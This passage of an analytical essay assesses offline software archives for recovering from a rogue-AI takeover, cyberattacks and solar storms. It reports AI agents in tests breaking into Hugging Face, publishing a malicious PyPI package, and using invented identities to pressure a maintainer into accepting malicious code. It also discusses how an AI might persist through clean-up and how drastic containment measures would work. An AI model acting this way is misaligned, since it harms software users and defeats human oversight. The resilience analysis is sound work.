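The size of *s* is therefore the main question. Most of *K* is the cost of chips, routers, cables and labour, and an archive of twenty computers supplies almost none of that. But with a few machines they trust, people can start building clean installers, copying them and checking other equipment, without spending the first week arguing about which laptops are safe. The saving is roughly the daily cost of staying shut down multiplied by the number of days gained. Gruetzemacher warns that a disruption of digital systems lasting only days could do tremendous damage to supply chains, so even a short gain might be valuable.

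Replacing equipment also brings confidence only if the new equipment is clean. A factory that designs its chips on compromised computers, or a router that fetches its first update from a compromised server, could bring the problem back. An archive can help with the software by giving people older software to compare it with or install instead, but it can do very little about the chips beyond supplying the few it holds.

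### The Hugging Face rebuild

A real case gives some idea of how far ordinary methods go. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts Hugging Face's 23-page account with OpenAI's much shorter one. Outsiders therefore know about the repair mostly from Hugging Face, which knows its own systems best but also has a reputation to protect.

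Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, before it knew whose models were responsible. Its staff closed the hole, removed the intruder's foothold, rebuilt the compromised servers and replaced the affected passwords and keys. They found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. They also checked the company's published packages and its container images, the ready-made copies of software from which servers start, and found them clean.

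The repair was larger than that summary suggests. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* relays a post-mortem according to which the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images. The agents had scattered pieces of code from a hacking test across the servers. Staff struggled to tell these from rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence, and rebuilt any system they had doubts about. According to the post-mortem itself, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), the measures that worked included the mass replacement of credentials and "immutable infrastructure", the practice of replacing servers instead of modifying them.

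Ordinary clean rebuilding seems to have been enough, because the clean images were intact and outside specialists were available to help. A computing archive would have added nothing, so *b* in the decision rule was zero. The accounts all date from July, within three weeks of the intrusion, so something may have survived that had not yet been found. But by Gruetzemacher's measure this was at most a Class 0 incident, well below the recoverable band, and nobody would expect an archive to help.

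The company replaced a third of its infrastructure partly because it couldn't distinguish dangerous code from harmless code. After a much wider attack, the demand for clean software would likewise depend on how many machines people suspected, which could be far more than the AI had altered. That is a reason to store clean software in quantity. However, the models were looking for answers to a test and, as far as these accounts show, were not trying to survive the clean-up. An AI that wanted to persist would have had good reason to target the images.

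Hugging Face also had trouble with its tools when its staff wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial services they tried first blocked the requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran an open-weight model, which anybody can download, on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. They advise other companies to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident.

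That is an argument for storing a capable AI model in advance, which few people would think of putting in an archive. Including one would be awkward, because it needs much stronger hardware than a box of small computers, and people who had just fought off a hostile AI might hesitate to trust another. Credentials are a further difficulty. Hugging Face had to issue new ones, which a stored copy of old software can't do. After a society-wide attack, every bank, hospital and ministry would have to establish again who was allowed to do what.

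### What three drastic countermeasures would leave

Containing an AI that had spread around the world might itself cause most of the damage. Vermeer examines three measures that the United States could conceivably take alone and at short notice, each of which would leave different things to rebuild: nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI tools. He leaves out more local steps, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres. These would do less damage, and he thinks they would be better wherever people could identify the targets.

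The first would use a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), the burst of energy from a nuclear explosion far above the ground, to wreck the electronics on which the AI runs. Near its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre wire. Each explosion produces fields close to that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Other nuclear powers might mistake the attack for a first strike and retaliate.

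The pulse might also do more damage to power lines, which are exposed, than to the AI's hardware. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and large data centres may have comparable protection. Vermeer warns that an AI with shielded robots or its own backups might be left better off than the people who launched the attack, who would have crippled their own power and communications. If the attack did work, people would have to rebuild the electricity supply first, and a computing archive would not contain the transformers they needed. The archive would have a fair chance of surviving. Longer wires pick up more of the pulse, and whether a device is switched on also matters, so a small computer stored unplugged in a metal box is about as safe as electronics can be. It would be one of the few dependable computers in the region, but its owner would have little to connect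 it to.

An internet shutdown would leave the machines running but unable to reach one another. Vermeer looks at three methods:

- Operators could stop the directory that turns names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its root servers, nine of them with headquarters in the United States, and most lookups would probably fail after a day. A clever AI could simply use the numbers.
- The large backbone networks could withdraw the routes by which data travels. This would take control over nearly all of them at once, and most are probably outside the United States.
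- People could physically disconnect the places where networks and undersea cables meet. There are more than a thousand exchange points and over 600 active or planned cables, but disabling the top ten or twenty exchanges and some key groups of cables might disrupt a significant majority of traffic.

None of these would remove the AI. Vermeer points out that people would then have to organise its eradication without using the internet.

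This is the strongest of the three cases for an archive. The hardware works and the power may be on, but a technician in a provincial hospital can't download an installer, look up an error message or ask a vendor for help. A nearby copy of the right software and manuals would help her far more than film stored in an Arctic mine, which is a reason to prefer many modest kits to one impressive vault. The benefit would shrink once connections returned, unless the vendors had also been compromised.

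The third measure is to use other software against the rogue AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves everywhere and starve the rogue AI of computing power, and a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete it. He thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two measures, but calls them highly speculative. A hunter/killer AI that stays under human control may be too constrained to win, though it could have whole data centres to run on while the rogue AI had to use whatever computing power it could find. Gruetzemacher would reserve these tools for the search for remnants of the rogue AI, because they don't quickly cut an AI off from what it needs.

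The vermin, programs designed to spread and modify themselves, would do the least damage to physical equipment and possibly the most to confidence in software. Computers everywhere would contain them and the remains of the rogue AI. Vermeer treats an off switch for the vermin as optional, partly because the AI might exploit it and partly because recovery might be a secondary concern in such a crisis. People would later want to wipe their machines and install software that predates both the AI and the vermin. They would have plenty of working hardware, so an archive of code and tested build tools could be useful even without spare computers.

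### Whether leaders would act sooner

An archive might also have value even if nobody ever opened it. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will hesitate to order a shutdown that could ruin their own country, and that the AI may become impossible to dislodge while they hesitate. He thinks they would be more willing to give the order if they knew the country could cope and rebuild. His argument is about resilience in general, with food, medicines and electricity as the priorities, and he doesn't say that a store of software would have the same effect.

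The officials and analysts in RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise wanted something similar to an archive. In Smith and colleagues' scenario, the cyberattack killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and participants learned only a week later in the story that rogue AI agents were behind it and had begun taking over factories. All four groups concluded that critical infrastructure might be too badly compromised to recover easily, and asked for backups they could reset it to. Participants in one group added that they could no longer trust ordinary telecommunications and would need a separate system.

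Participants raised many other obstacles in the same discussions. In every session, they questioned whether the United States could carry out a wide shutdown at all. They didn't know which systems to unplug first, and they wanted estimates of the harm their own emergency measures would do. In the published summary of October 2025, Smith and colleagues report that many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to an AI that had spread so far. A request for backups in a two-hour game is also weak evidence of what officials would fund, since they didn't have to pay for it.

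A simple model shows how large an archive would need to be to affect the decision to order a shutdown. Let *π* be the probability, in a leader's judgement, that the AI will do damage *D* unless somebody stops it. Let *e* be the chance that a shutdown would stop it, and *H* the harm the shutdown itself would do. Ordering the shutdown makes sense if the expected damage it prevents, *πeD*, is greater than *H*, that is, if *π* > *H*/(*eD*).

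If *H* is 100, *D* is 400 and *e* is one half, the leader should act once *π* passes 50%. Most of *H* consists of people without food, water, medicine or power. If a computing archive reduced *H* by 2%, the threshold would fall to 49%, and the archive would change the decision only if the leader's estimate of *π* lay between 49% and 50%. If it reduced *H* by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 40%, which could easily change the decision. But a few hundred kits seem unlikely to do that unless they restored something that many other services depend on, such as the electricity grid's control systems.

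Doubts about the shutdown have a larger effect. If *e* is a quarter instead of a half, the threshold is 100%, so the leader should act only when certain. Vermeer's findings suggest that these doubts are well founded, and a better software archive doesn't resolve them.

The leader must also know about the archive and trust it. During a crisis, an adviser might persuade a leader by citing a recent test, such as technicians restarting a regional hospital network from the archive in four days, but few leaders would be persuaded just by hearing that a charity had buried some computers. The indirect argument therefore supports only archives that are large, officially recognised and regularly tested, which means the upper tiers. Gruetzemacher suspects that government plans for national emergencies may be less robust than they should be, and an untested archive would deserve the same suspicion.

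Leaders with a lower threshold for acting will also sometimes shut down a country over a false alarm. Gruetzemacher wants very high confidence before any Class 2 measure for this reason, but people who felt sure of a quick recovery might demand less confidence.

Further exercises could test part of this cheaply. Smith and colleagues plan more runs, and some may assume that the government has already invested in protecting infrastructure. An organiser could tell half the groups that tested archives existed and see whether those groups ordered a shutdown earlier than the others. The results would still come from a game, but no direct evidence currently supports the claim that archives would affect such decisions.

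### Whether it would deter an AI

Gruetzemacher also expects that an AI considering a takeover would find planning harder, and so might hold back, if it faced a society that could credibly shut it down and recover. He thinks the threat of a shutdown may not be credible as long as carrying it out would be ruinous.

Deterrence works only on an adversary that makes plans, cares about failing and is unsure of winning. The swarm of unsophisticated agents has no strategy to abandon, and a superintelligence with its own industry has little to fear from an archive. An archive might therefore deter only the capable but dependent AI in the middle of the band, and even that is doubtful. Gruetzemacher notes that an AI which knew its developers would soon replace it might take significant risks, since it would lose everything by waiting. An AI under no such pressure might wait until it was better entrenched.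 That would give people time, which is valuable if they use it, but they could mistake the AI's patience for good behaviour.

An archive can reassure a leader or worry an AI only if they know about it, but publicity also makes it a target. Nuclear powers face a similar problem with missile submarines, which they acknowledge publicly while keeping their positions secret. But an official programme with yearly exercises, a budget and hundreds of staff would be much less able to hide its locations than a volunteer who buries a copy, and official programmes are the ones that might persuade a head of government.

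### How likely the band is

All of this depends on *p*₂, the chance that such an incident occurs while the archive exists, and on how often it would fall in the part of the band where ordinary sources of clean software have failed. A funder has to come up with a number without much help. Neither Gruetzemacher nor Vermeer gives a probability for the recoverable band, and Smith and colleagues, who wrote their scenario to help officials prepare, don't forecast how likely it is.

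We can also work out how likely the band would need to be for an archive to cover its cost. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a shutdown costs a country $1 billion a day, that an archive would end it two days sooner, and that the archive has a 20% chance of being intact, clean and usable when needed. Its expected value in this situation is then *p*₂ × 0.2 × $2 billion, or $400 million times *p*₂. If the archive cost $4 million over its lifetime, it would cover its cost when *p*₂ was above 1%. If it saved only half a day, *p*₂ would need to be above 4%.

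Someone who takes hostile AI seriously could accept either number, but the two days saved are harder to justify. An archive saves time only if several things happen together. The AI must have reached the vendors, the mirror sites and the offline backups that companies keep against ransomware, or people must believe that it has. It must also have missed the archive, and people must then have beaten it. If enough clean copies survived elsewhere, as they did at Hugging Face, the archive would save no time, and no value of *p*₂ would make up for that.

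## Why untampered software may still be unsafe to restore

If people defeat a hostile AI, they might still be unwise to install archived software, even if it is the only software the AI never touched. Software has integrity if nobody has altered it since its authors released it, and it is secure if an attacker cannot break into it. Known-good software has integrity but may not be secure. For example, software on a disk sealed in 2015 could be unaltered and still let in anyone who knows about the flaws researchers have found since.

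A stored program also becomes less secure over time, even though it doesn't change. When developers release a fix, attackers can study it to work out what the flaw was, as NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* points out. People who install the fix are safe from that attack, but the archived copy still has the flaw.

### How quickly AI systems are finding old flaws

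This problem became much worse in 2026. In April the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to about 50 partner organisations to check their own software. According to Anthropic, many of the flaws the model found were ten or twenty years old. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years, so any copy archived during that time would contain it. In October a single researcher using AI took a week to find critical flaws in PHP, a language that runs much of the web, according to The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities*. Those flaws had gone unnoticed for more than ten years.

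Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners found more than 10,000 serious software flaws in the project's first weeks. Anthropic also used an AI model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as serious. Maintainers had so far patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, partly because many reports were recent and partly because the maintainers were overloaded.

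Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, is suspicious of these figures and objects that Anthropic withholds the details. He also rejects the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about that, old software is in more danger, because many more people can use the other models.

Counts from outside Anthropic also rose steeply. According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws in 2026 by 13 November, while another tracker counted 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck credits only 442 of the 2026 flaws to Anthropic, but a VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to searches with AI. FOSS Force's *Fresh Eyes on Old Code* (2026) cautions that a higher count doesn't mean software has got worse, since AI often reveals flaws that were already there. An archive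 may therefore hold the same flaws without the fixes.

An attacker doesn't need much money to search old code for flaws. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* (2026) describes a test in which the security company Forescout used AI to search ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that connects devices to a network. The team confirmed 99 flaws, 66 of them new, in about 90 hours. Model costs were at most about $2,300, not counting the work of building the system. The team compared this with roughly nine months of manual analysis in an earlier project. Some of the affected products no longer have a vendor to fix them, and after a disaster that might be true of much of what an archive holds.

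The archive's keepers should run the same kind of search before sealing a copy, but a clean result would be weak evidence that the software has no flaws. Forescout's system found only 33 of the 82 known flaws that the team tested it on, and it was weaker on errors of logic or design than on memory errors.

### How many of these flaws attackers use

Most published flaws never lead to an attack. Attackers have exploited just 1% of the flaws that AI found, according to Poireault (2026), *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, and about 1.4% of all flaws, according to VulnCheck figures in Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*. NDTV reports that the American cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed attacks on 283 flaws in roughly the first ten months of 2026, up from 245 in all of 2025. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI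 is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) cites a much larger increase, almost 100%, reported by Google. These organisations count different things, so the true rise is uncertain.

Attackers are also getting faster. VulnCheck's median time from a vulnerability's publication to the first attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm, measures the delay differently, and its average fell from 63 days in 2018 to 7 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* (2026).

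Ordinary criminals, then, would never try thousands of the unfixed flaws in an old copy, because they have limited time and choose the most profitable ones. A hostile AI with enough computing power could try a great many, and it would need only one that worked. The keepers also can't rely on the undiscovered flaws in a sealed copy staying undiscovered. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have seen several cases in which AI tools found a flaw and a different researcher then found it independently. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the developers will release updates more often as a result.

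The danger of restoring an old copy therefore depends on how people use it. Hundreds of known flaws hardly matter on an isolated computer that only compiles programs, but if remnants of the AI were still active, they could compromise the same software on a hospital's network within hours.

Waiting to seal an archive may have an advantage. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) lists a report that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, sees signs that the surge of AI-prompted patches has peaked. If researchers are using up a limited stock of old flaws, an archive sealed in 2028 could hold much sounder software than one sealed in 2025. But AI systems would also have had three more years in which they could tamper with that software.

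### Contamination before deposit

If somebody tampers with a program before it goes into a vault, later fingerprint checks will confirm only that the tampered version hasn't changed.

In December 2024, attackers got into the build system of Ultralytics, an open-source image analysis project. Kumari's *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* describes how they inserted malicious code into the project's packages on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Four releases contained the code and were later removed. An archive that collected the official packages while those releases were available would have stored the malicious code.

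AI agents have since done something similar without human attackers directing them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which the model Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company. A configuration error had given the model internet access, and it published a malicious package on PyPI after wrongly concluding that the registry was part of the simulation. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's automated security removed it.

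The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran another challenge 122 times across several models and found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It used invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer spotted the attempt and refused.

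Defenders stopped both attempts, and there is no evidence that either model was trying to plant something for the long term. Waiting a few months before archiving each new release would probably have kept the PyPI package out, because someone had time to notice it. The delay does little harm when the software will sit in storage anyway. Waiting gives much less protection against a patient intruder whose changes look like ordinary mistakes.

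If the maintainer had approved the code in AISI's test, the malicious version would have become the official one. Integrity checks would have passed, because nobody would have altered the release after it was published. Preventing this kind of contamination depends on careful reviewers, who are under pressure. OpenSSL, whose encryption software protects much of the internet's traffic, used to receive about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now receives as many as 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Only 43 of some 400 vulnerability reports over twelve months led to a published flaw, but engineers had to read them all.

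AI systems also write many of the repairs. Anthropic says that users of its Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with one of its models. Such repairs can make software much safer, but a misaligned model could use them to leave subtle weaknesses that a reviewer with a long queue might miss. Software from before about 2020 is almost free of this risk, which is the best reason to keep some of it.

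### The refresh dilemma

The keepers of an archive therefore have reasons both to update it often and to leave it alone. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, which publishes the Ubuntu version of Linux, has moved to a two-week update cycle because AI is finding so many flaws. An archive that followed the same schedule would take in new material 26 times a year, and each time someone would have to connect an outside drive or cable to it.

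Suppose each update has a 0.5% chance (an invented figure) of contaminating the archive, and each new copy overwrites the last. The chance that the archive is still clean after *n* updates is then 0.995ⁿ. After five years, that chance is 95% if the keepers update every six months and 52% if they update every two weeks. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because some of the risk comes from the new code, and the total amount of new code over five years is much the same however often the keepers collect it. Only the risk from handling the archive grows directly with the number of updates.

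Keeping several old copies is the usual compromise. For example, an archive might take a snapshot every six months and keep the last four. Three months after the latest snapshot, the copies are 3, 9, 15 and 21 months old. If people then discover an intruder that has been in the software for 12 months, the two newer copies are suspect and the two older ones are clean. The oldest copy is always between 18 and 24 months old, so an intruder that stays hidden for two years contaminates all four.

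Even after the 12-month intrusion, people would have to restore software that was 15 months old. According to NDTV, Google released 3,686 security fixes for the desktop version of Chrome between January and October 2026, compared with 270 in all of 2025. At the 2026 rate, a 15-month-old copy would lack about 5,500 fixes. Some of those would be for code that developers added later, so the old copy would have many of the flaws but not all of them.

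The keepers could do better by also keeping one snapshot a year permanently, ideally on disks that physically cannot be overwritten. Then, even if an intruder had been hidden for 30 months, the latest clean copy would be no more than three and a half years old, provided that the archive had been running that long.

Newer copies are not always safer either. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses fixes that developers have made on a project's main branch but not in the version they release to users. Patches can also break things. Hendrix and Faler link outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration in November 2026 to the rush to install patches. An archive therefore needs software that people have run for a while, with later fixes stored separately so that users can decide which to apply.

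### Choosing which copy to trust

To pick the right snapshot, people must know roughly when the intrusion began. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) examines a small version of this problem in AI agents that run on a user's own computer and store their memory, instructions and settings in files there. An attacker who takes over such an agent can make it corrupt those files.

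In the recovery experiment, the researchers backed up the files, made one legitimate change, corrupted the files and then restored the backup. In one arrangement the agent's account could reach the backups, and in the other a separate account protected them. Both recovered from ordinary corruption, but when the attack also destroyed any backups the agent could reach, only the protected ones survived. The researchers then tried eight more attacks with protected backups, and each time they restored identical, working files. The results support storing an archive where a compromised system can't write to it, but they come from one Linux setup whose kernel and backup system the researchers assumed to be sound.

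The researchers also knew which backup to restore. Chen and colleagues say that choosing a trustworthy one remains an unsolved problem, and their tests of detection software show why. One detector flagged all 55 attacks but also 58 of 60 harmless runs, and a tool that checks files for changes caught 52 attacks but raised false alarms in 32 of the harmless runs. With so many false alarms, it would be hard to tell when an intrusion happened. Each restoration in the main comparison also erased the legitimate change, so restoring an older backup to be safe means losing more work.

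Factories face the same problem after ransomware attacks. Chiu (2026), in *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery*, reviews academic studies, official guidance and incident reports, and lists nine ways recoveries fail. One is backup over-trust, in which staff assume without checking that the newest or most available backup is clean, complete and suitable. Restoring a contaminated login system or engineer's workstation can then bring the attacker back. Chiu recommends choosing a backup based on evidence that it is clean and that its parts work together, even if a newer one exists.

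His review has no figures on how often this happens, and he left reinfection during recovery out of his main list because the public evidence was too weak. His recommendation is still useful to an archive's keepers. They could store a record with each snapshot showing who built it, from what source and which tests it passed, since people choosing between four copies in a crisis would have little other information to guide them.

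### Decay and compatibility

A copy may be clean and reasonably secure and still fail to start. Flash drives and solid-state drives store data as trapped electric charge, which leaks away if the drives go unpowered for years, and faster in heat. Film and archival optical discs last longer, but they need a working reader. Some capacitors in the spare computers' power supplies dry out, and the batteries in a solar kit lose capacity even when unused. The small battery that keeps a computer's clock running goes flat, and a machine with the wrong date may reject valid security certificates.

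Stored software may also depend on equipment, files or services that have changed since it was archived. An operating system from 2020 may lack the driver (the program that controls a device) for a network card made in 2026. An old database program may be unable to open files saved by a newer version. Some commercial software will not run without contacting the vendor's licence server, and that server may be down or the vendor gone. Open-source software mostly avoids the licence problem. The kit's own computers avoid the driver problem if somebody has tested them with the stored software, but surviving machines outside the kit may still lack drivers.

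Chiu describes factories where staff may rebuild every server and still be unable to schedule production. A production system may need a login service, order data, recipes and quality records, and one missing part can stop it from producing anything valid. An archive would contain none of this local data.

Decay and incompatibility are easier to deal with than tampering because nobody is trying to conceal them. Someone who takes a kit out once a year, starts it and rebuilds a small program will find most of the faults and can replace the failed parts. A kit that nobody has started for ten years might work perfectly, but its owners have no good reason to think so. Testing would therefore be a large part of what a funder pays for.

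### What the technical remedies leave open

Programmers have developed three methods that would make an archive more trustworthy, each addressing a different weakness. With reproducible builds, several people independently compile the same source code and get exactly the same binary file. If the result differs from the official package, somebody has interfered. This method could have exposed the Ultralytics attack, in which the packages contained code missing from the project's source. It would not have helped if the maintainer in AISI's test had given in, because everyone would then have compiled the same malicious source and got identical files. It could also fail if all the builders used a compiler with the same hidden back door.

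Building a compiler from a tiny seed addresses that last problem, which Thompson demonstrated. People start with a program small enough to check by hand, use it to build a slightly more capable tool, and continue until they have a modern compiler. GNU Guix, a free software project, has done this from a seed of 357 bytes. If an archive contains such a seed and the source code for every later stage, its users don't have to trust an old compiler. But they usually still have to trust the operating system the seed runs on, and the later stages contain far more source code than one person could read. A clean compiler also doesn't remove flaws from the programs it compiles.

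Formal verification deals with security more directly. Developers write a precise description of what a program should do and prove mathematically that the code does it. The best-known verified program is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Its proof rules out the kinds of errors that AI systems have been finding in other software, but only for the properties it covers. The specification may also omit something important, and verification takes so much work that no one has applied it to a full desktop system or a web browser. An archive could use verified software for a few critical jobs, such as keeping programs on a machine separate, but would need ordinary software for the rest.

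None of these methods checks the hardware. Even seL4's proof assumes that the processor does what its manual describes. A modern chip has billions of transistors, so nobody can inspect it the way they could inspect 357 bytes. Untampered chips can also be insecure. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a design flaw in most modern processors that could let one program read another's data.

The keepers can reduce the risk by storing computers made before capable AI existed. They can also compile the same source code on machines with processors from different manufacturers. If the results match, it is unlikely that either processor corrupted them unless the same attacker reached both, because both would have had to make the same change. But this comparison checks only the compiled program, and a tampered chip could still misbehave when running it later.

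These methods let the keepers use build tools from before 2020, whose integrity is hard to doubt, to compile recent source code that contains the latest fixes. They would probably need several intermediate compiler versions, because old compilers often can't handle new code. The result would be free of any back door in recent compilers, but it could still contain malicious changes made to the recent source.

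### How much each weakness lowers *q*

In the decision rule, *q* is the chance that an archive survives, is clean and is usable. The table gives invented but reasonable figures for a tier-two archive with spaced-out snapshots and occasional tests, assuming it has survived. Each figure is the chance that the archive meets the condition in that row, given that it meets those in the rows above.

| Condition | After a hostile AI, on a network | After a hostile AI, kept isolated | After a solar storm |
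|---|---|---|---|
| Free of tampering that would matter | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Secure enough for the job | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| In working order and compatible | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

If the archive also had a 70% chance of surviving, the networked figure would fall to about 0.20, the value assumed in the earlier break-even calculation. An old film vault might score 0.99 for integrity but only 0.2 for security on a network and 0.1 for being in working order and compatible, which gives a product of about 0.02.

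Keeping the restored machines isolated nearly doubles the combined figure in the hostile-AI situation, but it reduces the added value *b*. Decay and incompatibility lower *q* in every situation. Regular testing could raise the factor for them from 0.70 to perhaps 0.90, which would raise the combined figure for networked machines from 0.28 to 0.36.

Contamination is the hardest factor to estimate. The 0.80 could be 0.95 if AI systems rarely tamper with widely used software, or 0.40 if a capable system has been doing so unnoticed for years. At 0.40, the networked figure would be 0.14, and testing for faults would not reveal the difference. A permanent copy made before such systems existed is the best protection against this, even though it has the most unfixed flaws.

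## Value in cyberattacks and solar storms

Funders who doubt that a hostile AI will attack might still pay for an archive if its use in more ordinary disasters justified the cost. The third term of the decision rule covers these disasters, and two of its factors look promising. Cyberattacks happen every year, so *p*₃ is high, and a solar storm doesn't tamper with software, so *q*₃ is higher than it would be after an AI takeover. The added value, *b*₃, is the weak factor because companies and governments already prepare for these disasters. An archive adds value only if it holds something that the disaster takes away and nobody else can supply.

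### Solar storms and the power supply

The Sun occasionally throws out a vast cloud of magnetised gas. If the cloud reaches the Earth, it disturbs its magnetic field, and the changing magnetic field creates an electric field in the ground. The electric field is weak, a few volts per kilometre in a severe storm, but it acts along the whole length of a power line. A field *E* along a line of length *L* produces a voltage *V* = *EL*, so 5 volts per kilometre along a 200-kilometre line produces 1,000 volts. If the line, its transformers and the return path through the earth have a total resistance of 5 ohms, the storm drives a current of 200 amperes through them.

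Engineers design large transformers for alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. The current from a solar storm changes over minutes, so it affects a transformer almost like direct current. It magnetises the iron core in one direction until, for part of each cycle, the core can't be magnetised any further. The transformer then heats up and lowers the grid's voltage.

The length of the outage depends on whether the voltage collapses before heat ruins the transformers. If it does, automatic switches disconnect the lines and most of the equipment survives. In March 1989 a solar storm brought down Québec's grid in about 90 seconds, and some six million people lost power for roughly nine hours. If the heat ruins transformers first, the outage could last far longer. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and replacing one takes months or even years, according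 to Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues in *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*. They also describe a small-scale case with a different cause, a 2013 sniper attack that disabled 17 transformers at a Californian substation. The repairs and improvements took about a month and cost roughly $100 million.

Undersea cables face a milder version of the problem. Solar storms don't affect the light in the fibre, but the repeaters that boost it get their power from a conductor that runs the length of the cable. The 1989 storm put about 700 volts across a transatlantic cable, which kept working. A much larger storm might overload some cables' power supplies, though no one has observed this.

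A solar storm poses very little danger to computers directly. A field of 5 volts per kilometre produces 0.0005 volts across a ten-centimetre circuit board. A surge on the mains could still damage a plugged-in computer.

Estimates of how often severe storms occur differ widely. The usual benchmark is the Carrington event of 1859, which damaged telegraph lines and produced auroras visible in Cuba. In 2012 the physicist Pete Riley put the chance of another at about 12% per decade. In 2019 David Moriña and colleagues used a different statistical method and put it between 0.46% and 1.88% per decade. Over an archive's twenty-year lifetime, the highest figure gives a 23% chance and the lowest about 0.9%. Denkenberger and colleagues also cite evidence of two storms in the last 2,000 years that were much stronger than the Carrington event, a rate of about 1% per decade.

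The cost is just as uncertain. A 2013 report for the insurance market Lloyd's estimated that a Carrington-sized storm could leave 20 to 40 million Americans without power for between 16 days and two years, at a cost of $0.6 trillion to $2.6 trillion. Nearly all of that range comes from not knowing how many transformers would fail. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, had concluded a year earlier that voltage collapse was more likely than widespread transformer failure, and would cut power for hours or days. The storm of May 2024, the strongest in about two decades, disrupted satellite navigation but caused no major blackout, though it was weaker than the Carrington storm of 1859.

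Denkenberger and colleagues are more pessimistic. They think a Carrington-sized storm could disable electrical systems at high latitudes, which may represent 10% of the world's electricity and industry, and that an extreme storm could do so globally. Their paper relies on sources from 2019 or earlier, and two of its authors work for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a charity that develops preparations for such catastrophes. The paper is better evidence of the worst conceivable damage from a storm than of the likely damage.

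### What an archive could do in a long blackout

A solar storm does not alter software, so fingerprints, old compilers and proofs of integrity add nothing. Spare computers add little, because the existing ones will work again once they have power. The most useful item in a tier-two kit might be its solar panel, which could charge any laptop in the building.

Many essential services have prepared for the first few days of a blackout. Hospitals and telephone exchanges have generators, and grid operators have plans for a "black start", in which a few power stations that need no outside electricity restart the rest. Once the generators ran out of fuel, a kit could keep a clinic's patient list available or run a radio link between two towns. But a clinic with an ordinary laptop, a solar panel and a printed list of its patients would have most of these benefits.

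Offline instructions are more promising, although the most urgent ones have nothing to do with computers. Denkenberger and colleagues point out that the world has only a few months of stored food, so after a widespread, lasting loss of power people would have to grow more without industry. They suggest burning wood from landfills for fertiliser, planting more beans and other nitrogen-fixing crops, and using ships fitted with sails. They estimate that only thousands of people know about such measures, many of which are untested. They also want a global network of shortwave radios to tell people that a plan exists. Printed leaflets and radios would serve this purpose. GitHub's film archive on Svalbard would be a poor substitute because few farmers could get to the mine, even though its Tech Tree covers pre-industrial technology.

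Suppose an archive costs $4 million over twenty years and has a 62% chance of being clean and usable, the figure suggested above for a solar storm. If the chance of a Carrington-sized storm in that time is 23%, a usable archive must prevent about $28 million of damage in the storm to cover its cost. If the chance is 0.9%, it must prevent roughly $700 million. Spread over a hundred kits, that is between $280,000 and $7 million each. A kit that kept a water system running could conceivably prevent $280,000 of damage, but much of that benefit would come from its panel and radio. These figures also favor the archive, because they assume that every kit survives and that every such storm causes a long blackout.

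### Spare electronics after a nuclear pulse

A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse acts on long power lines much as a solar storm does, but it begins with an intense burst, lasting less than a millionth of a second, that a solar storm lacks. At the peak strength that Vermeer gives, the burst could put 5,000 volts across the ten-centimetre circuit board from the earlier example, ten million times what the solar storm produced. The pulse can therefore damage electronics directly, as well as the power supply they depend on. A shielded spare is worth having whoever set off the explosion, including a government trying to stop a rogue AI.

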